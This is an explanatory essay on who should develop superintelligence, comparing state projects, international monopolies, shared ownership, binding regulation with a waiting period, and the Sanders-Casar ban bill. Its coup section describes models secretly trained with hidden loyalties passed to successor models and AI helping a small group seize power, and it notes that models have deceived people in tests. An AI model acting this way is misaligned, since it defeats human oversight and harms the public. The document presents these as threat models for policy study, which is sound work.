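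The two countries contain only about 5% of the world's population. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The survey question was about products, not superintelligence, but the responses suggest that a worldwide vote might be much closer than an American one.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared the views of American voters and AI experts. Respondents could choose to accelerate AI progress, keep the present rate, slow down or pause indefinitely, and the voters preferred slower development than the experts did. Both groups preferred that international bodies and agreements, rather than national governments or the companies themselves, manage most of the risk from advanced AI.

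## Alternatives to leaving development to private companies

Alternatives to leaving development to private companies include giving the work to an international body or a national government, spreading ownership of the companies more widely, regulating them, and banning superintelligence altogether. These options differ in how safe the technology would be and who would gain power. A project that prevented accidents could still help someone become a dictator.

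### A state project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories and cloud providers to join it more or less voluntarily, under something like a defence contract, rather than be seized by Congress. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site. He argued that no start-up can protect its models from Chinese spies. He also thought that someone with real authority would have to decide, during a race, to give up part of the American lead to work on safety.

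That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its first recommendation. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a definition closer to superintelligence. It wanted Congress to offer leading AI and cloud companies long contracts, and the Defense Department to give the project its top priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders first. Critics pointed out that the commission offered little evidence of a similar programme in China.

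Under either plan, mostly the same people who build AI now would still build it, but the government would direct them. The original Manhattan Project also relied on companies, and DuPont built the project's plutonium reactors for a fee of one dollar.

Some legislators would keep nationalisation as a fallback. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal programme to test advanced AI. The bill's text on congress.wiki mentions "potential nationalization" as one possible measure if superintelligence seems likely to arise.

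A single project would end the race between American companies, though teams inside it might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict, according to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI. Pooling every company's chips could lengthen the American lead and make it easier to pause. If the lead grew from six months to twelve, the project could spend most of a year studying a dangerous model and still finish first. But if China pooled its own chips in response, the lead might shrink back to six months. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

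The effect on security is uncertain too. One project has fewer systems to defend than five, and it could use the government's best protection. But it would also attract more determined attacks, and earlier. If it were very large, spies would have more employees to bribe and more buildings to break into. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker groups from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

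Rivals might go further than spying. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state which tried to dominate the world through AI should expect others to sabotage it with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. A company racing for profit might provoke the same reaction if it got far enough ahead, but a government that announces a Manhattan Project for AI makes its intentions clear.

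Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that a single project would do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power.

### The efficiency case for private firms

People who prefer private development also argue that governments are bad at this kind of work. NASA estimated in 2011 that it would have spent between $1.7 billion and $4 billion to develop the Falcon 9 rocket, which SpaceX said had cost about $300 million. A company risks bankruptcy if it wastes money, whereas a government programme often gets a larger budget.

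Several companies can also try different methods. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers based on formal logic. It spent roughly $400 million without reaching its main goals, and the field later advanced through neural networks instead. A single AGI project could also choose the wrong method, and nobody outside it would have the chips to try another.

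Competition also spreads the benefits, because companies have to sell good models cheaply and soon to win customers. A government monopoly could keep its best models for itself. Forethought suggests that a single project could let many firms adapt its models and compete to sell them. It adds that this arrangement would be easier to reverse than real competition, because it would depend on policy rather than on companies' need to stay in business.

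But governments can work quickly when they have a clear goal and plenty of money. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years for around $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion today. That is less than a third of what Anthropic expected to keep from its stock offering and private sale.

The efficiency argument is also weaker for superintelligence than for rockets. If AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up, a bureaucracy that slowed it down would not be a drawback. Efficiency is valuable for finding cures, making models cheaper and improving safety methods, but harmful if it mainly brings dangerous capabilities sooner.

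### An international project

The usual model for an international project is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its 25 member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and they publish the results.

A "CERN for AI" could be a laboratory for safety research, as Demis Hassabis has suggested, or it could build the most capable models itself. A safety laboratory would be fairly easy to create because it would take nothing away from the companies, but this also means it would not end the race between them. A laboratory that built frontier models would need far more money than CERN, whose budget is roughly $1.5 billion a year. Anthropic spent about six times CERN's annual budget on computing and infrastructure in half a year.

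Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). They proposed a consortium with the sole right to develop advanced AI, whose member states would ban anyone else from doing so. It would be highly secure, put safety first and share the benefits among its members. Miotti founded ControlAI, the group behind the British poll on banning AI smarter than humans.

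A monopoly has an advantage for safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, a lone team would win whatever it did, so it would gain nothing by skipping precautions and could wait until its researchers had solved the safety problem.

But the monopoly has to be real, and governments failed to create one for nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work, with inspections and no veto over punishments. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. A country leading in AI would similarly have to either give up its lead before it could trust the inspectors or ask its rivals to accept inspections while it kept the lead.

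International projects can be slow even when governments are willing. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, and hoped to switch it on in 2016. They now expect research to begin in 2034. A similar delay would defeat the purpose of an international AI project if companies kept building AI in the meantime, so the project would need an agreement that restrained them from the start.

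A smaller group of countries could move faster. Researchers at Forethought have suggested learning from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies created in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member began with about 61% of the shares, and other countries joined because a minority share was better than none. A similar AI project could start without China's consent, but it would still be a Western project, and Beijing might see it much as it would see an American one.

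### Shared ownership

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by the host government, and people and governments everywhere can buy shares. Bostrom doesn't present this as ideal, but he argues that it compares well with the realistic alternatives, particularly if AGI arrives soon, because company law and stock markets already exist while a new international organisation would take years to negotiate.

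The plan's main attraction is that it gives other countries less reason to fear losing the race. If Brazil and India owned large stakes in the leading American company, its success would make them richer. In the race model, shared ownership lowers the enmity between teams, which reduces their incentive to cut corners. A country that sabotaged the company would also damage its own investment.

However, owning shares does not necessarily bring control. Anthropic's listing let the public buy part of the company but left its founders with most of the votes. Broad ownership could reduce the externality problem, since shareholders across the world would also suffer from a catastrophe, but only if they could vote for more caution. It would still leave out most people, who have no money to invest. The host government could also tax away the profits, seize the company or order it to serve the military,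 so foreign owners would depend on its promise not to, even though they cannot vote in its elections.

Public ownership could benefit people who have no savings. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and every adult citizen would receive part of those shares. After ten years, the public would own a substantial share of each company. A government could instead take a stake directly, as the United States did in 2025 with about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

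Both methods are better at sharing profits than at limiting risk. A government that earns money from a company has a reason to regulate it leniently, and voters who receive dividends from AI may not welcome a pause in its development.

### Binding rules for private companies

Dario Amodei would leave development to companies but regulate them by law. In September he proposed three steps, which need not happen in order: evaluators embedded in individual companies, industry-wide standards and speed limits among democracies, and agreements with authoritarian governments. He notes that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products could be breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from restricting supply together.

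In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies must assess the dangers of their models.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Companies must have their models tested and their safety work audited.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law makes Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary promise compulsory.
4. **Speed limits.** A waiting period prevents full recursive self-improvement.
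5. **Pacing.** The law keeps capabilities from outrunning safety.

Mowshowitz supports most of this but asks who would decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

The waiting period is Amodei's most original idea. After a company trained a model that advances the frontier, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to develop a more capable one. People would study the new model during that time. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

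An example shows why even a short delay matters. Suppose today's best model helps a company build a better one in six months, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. Without a waiting period, new models arrive after 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25 months, and so on. The gaps shrink so fast that the company would in theory produce an unlimited number of generations before the year ended. If each new model must first sit idle, the results are very different:

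| Waiting period | New models in the first year | New models by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| 14 days | 3 | 27 |
| 60 days | 2 | 7 |
| 90 days | 2 | 5 |

In reality, training runs take time and chips are scarce, so progress would hit other limits first. But the table shows that the rule would hardly affect progress while a new model takes many months to build, and would become the main restraint once AI makes development very fast.

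Anthropic's own 14-day rule exempts safety work, Freedom Bunker reports, and Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time. In the example, Anthropic's rule would be almost as good as the proposed law in the first year and far weaker in the second. The company has a reason to choose a shorter wait, since its rivals do not have to wait at all. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

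The rule would be hard to write well. A company could make many small updates and claim that none advanced the frontier. It could keep using last month's model, which might be nearly as good. It could also describe its work as safety research, which is hard to separate from capability research, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this, so the speed limit depends on the third principle as well as the fourth.

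Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, raises a more basic objection. He complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. He also makes the familiar charge of regulatory capture. Regulators do fail, as American aviation officials did with the Boeing 737 MAX. But officials who can delay a model have much less power than officials who own one, so the objection is stronger against a state project. Courts and legislators can also overrule a licensing agency, and Congress could require it to publish its reasons.

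OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules in September, so two of the leading companies now say they want binding law. So far they have the voluntary White House accord, which also covers a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can sue the signatories for breaking it. The accord may still help if it gets companies used to auditors before a law requires them. It could also weaken the case for that law by letting politicians say they have already acted.

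### Prohibition

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause other advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce both measures. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in Britain are also seeking a ban.

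The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a summary that Sanders released three weeks earlier covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording would have banned AGI, whereas the new wording permits a system that only equals people. The bill still forbids a system that is slightly better than people, so its limit is well below most definitions of superintelligence.

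The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in Anthropic's draft bill, and the department's secretary would adjust the figure every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit a plan before starting and get approval before release.

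The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. This may be the most drastic part of the bill. Models have already deceived people in tests, so a strict official could apply the ban to products that millions of people rely on. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs, but how much AI the bill would allow would depend on how the department interpreted these characteristics.

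The penalties are severe:

- **Prison.** Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could serve up to 20 years. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.
- **Exclusion.** Other offenders could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.
- **Dissolution.** A company could suffer what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means losing its charter and closing permanently.
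- **Forfeiture.** The government could take intellectual property and assets connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

These penalties partly solve the problem of companies that cannot pay for a catastrophe. Executives who might spend 20 years in prison have a personal reason to refuse a risky order, and the government can punish them before any disaster occurs.

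Several employees of frontier companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some potential allies hesitated. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

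Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a prohibition based on hardware. Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 operations and running speed at 10^20 operations a second. Without the speed limit, a company could run millions of copies of a permitted model. He would make developers strictly liable for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Narrower tools would face lighter rules. His training cap is a hundred times higher than the Sanders-Casar threshold and roughly equal to what today's leading models use, so companies could keep their current models but not go further.

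Any fixed cap on computing power weakens as training methods improve. A government can lower the cap, but then more people have to obey it. MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 advanced chips. A group that size costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and many universities own one. Advanced chips are still easier to track than software because a handful of companies make nearly all of them.

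A national ban also raises the question of what authoritarian rivals would do, and the bill's sponsors accept that the United States cannot solve the problem alone. Their bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and allows for export controls. But the pause at home would begin immediately, before any other country had agreed to anything. Casar says no other industry works through voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for compulsory rules, but it doesn't address the demand that China stop at the same time.

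Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and Mowshowitz wants him to separate the two claims. Would Amodei want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined and inspectors could verify it? If so, his dispute with the prohibitionists is about whether such a pause is achievable. If he would still refuse because he values AI's benefits and believes companies can build it safely, he needs to defend that belief more fully.

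### Concentration of power

People who have tried to seize a country have usually needed help from many others. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers who might refuse.

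They describe three routes to such a coup. A head of state could openly order the government to use AI systems that obey him instead of the law. A developer could secretly train a model to serve him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to later ones it helped build. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who might resist. Plotters could also combine these routes. For example, a president might begin with loyal military systems and rely on a company to help hide what they can do.

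A single state project makes all three easier. If only one organisation has the most advanced AI, nobody outside it has an equally capable system to fight back with. Few outsiders would have the skill to find a secret loyalty, or a commercial reason to expose one. The project would also be close to the president and the armed forces, whereas several companies are at least partly independent of the state and each other. Forethought suggests banning a single project from lobbying, buying advertising or investing in the media, but asks what would make it respect those limits once it became very powerful.

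Secrecy would add to the danger. Officials kept the purpose of the Manhattan Project from most of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

Having several projects also has a disadvantage, because each one adds a group of people who could attempt a coup. Suppose each project has a 1% chance per year of containing someone who attempts one. If there is only one project and attempts succeed 80% of the time, the risk of a successful coup is 0.8% a year. With five projects, the chance of at least one attempt rises to about 4.9%. If the other projects can defeat four-fifths of attempts, the risk of a successful coup is nearly 1%, slightly higher than with a single project. If they can defeat nine-tenths, the risk is about 0.5%, which is lower than with a single project. The case for several companies therefore assumes that they stay close in capability. If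 recursive self-improvement let one pull far ahead, the others would offer little protection.

A strong argument for government development is that the public can hold a government to account. Voters can remove a president, courts can overrule him, and Congress can cut off funding. The public has no comparable power over the head of a company. Seven founders control most of Anthropic's general votes, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority at Meta, and OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Aschenbrenner thought that if private laboratories built superintelligence, a chief executive might plausibly gain the power to overthrow the US government. He preferred institutions whose checks and balances had worked for more than two centuries.

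This argument is right about ordinary decisions, such as how much to spend on safety or which customers to serve. It is less convincing about a coup, because a chief executive would generally be easier to stop than a president. Police can arrest a chief executive, a judge can freeze the company's money, and the army can surround its data centres. A president with his own AI project already commands many of the people who would have to arrest him. The checks on him also rely on officials who refuse illegal orders, whom AI could replace. A company poses the greater danger only if its AI becomes strong enough to defeat the state, or if it works with people inside the state.

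State ownership does not require a monopoly, however. In 1952 the US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. It could likewise run two AI projects under different branches of government, or run one and give private auditors and Congress equally capable models to check it with. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend precautions that would help under either state or private ownership: developers should train models to refuse to assist a coup, outsiders should test the models for secret loyalties, and no small group should have exclusive access to the strongest systems.

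An international project would divide control between governments, making it harder for any one leader to stage a coup. But if this world monopoly failed, people would have nowhere to escape to. A prohibition on advanced AI would most directly avoid the danger of someone using it to seize power, but the officials enforcing it would need wide powers to inspect computers.

### Washington and Beijing

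The US government opposes most of these alternatives. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He may not have meant the word as researchers do, because in the same speech he ordered that American documents use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which he thought sounded fake. But he plainly sees AI as a race with China that the United States must win. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

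The US government has still taken some steps towards oversight. In June, Trump created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, and he later announced an AI Force and an AI czar, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He has not proposed a state project to build AGI. The closest thing is the Genesis Mission, an AI platform for scientific research that relies partly on private companies. In November 2025, he ordered the Energy Department to build it.

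Congress may become more sympathetic to a pause and a ban. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants both measures at the top of their agenda. The Sanders-Casar bill will expire with the old Congress in January 2027, so its sponsors must reintroduce it. If it passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Narrower rules on testing or incident reports have a much better chance, particularly if the companies support them.

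The Chinese government regulates AI more tightly at home but has not proposed to stop developing it. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their models and pass a security assessment that focuses on political content. China has not centralised development in a state laboratory either, since its strongest models come from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In July 2025, its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which could set common standards but would not have a monopoly on building AI.

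Besides the hotline for AI incidents, the two governments agreed in September to further talks. Washington calls these a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls them an AI dialogue. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate in this way but keep its limits on chip exports. Beijing resents the limits, but they give Washington something to offer in a negotiation.

### The options compared

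The ratings in the table are judgements based on the arguments above, assuming each option works roughly as its supporters intend. Feasibility refers to the United States in late 2026 or, for an international project, to the major powers.

| Option | Racing | Security | Safety incentives | Concentration of power | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single state project | Ends between American companies; may intensify with China | Better protection, but stronger attacks | Less commercial pressure, more military pressure | Very high | Possible, but Washington prefers private companies |
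| International monopoly | Ends if every major power joins | One well-guarded target, but many governments with access | Strong, because no rival can overtake it | High, but divided between states | Very low |
| Open Global Investment | Continues, with less hostility between countries | Much as now | Better only if ordinary shareholders can vote | Profits spread widely; control may not | Moderate, since stock markets already exist |
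| Private companies under binding law | Slower at home; continues abroad | The law can set minimum standards | Depends on the regulator's skill and independence | Moderate, with several companies below the state | Moderate for narrow rules, low for speed limits |
| Prohibition | Ends if worldwide; otherwise may move abroad | Fewer dangerous models to steal | Very strong, because executives risk prison | Low from AI, though enforcers gain power | Low while Trump is president |
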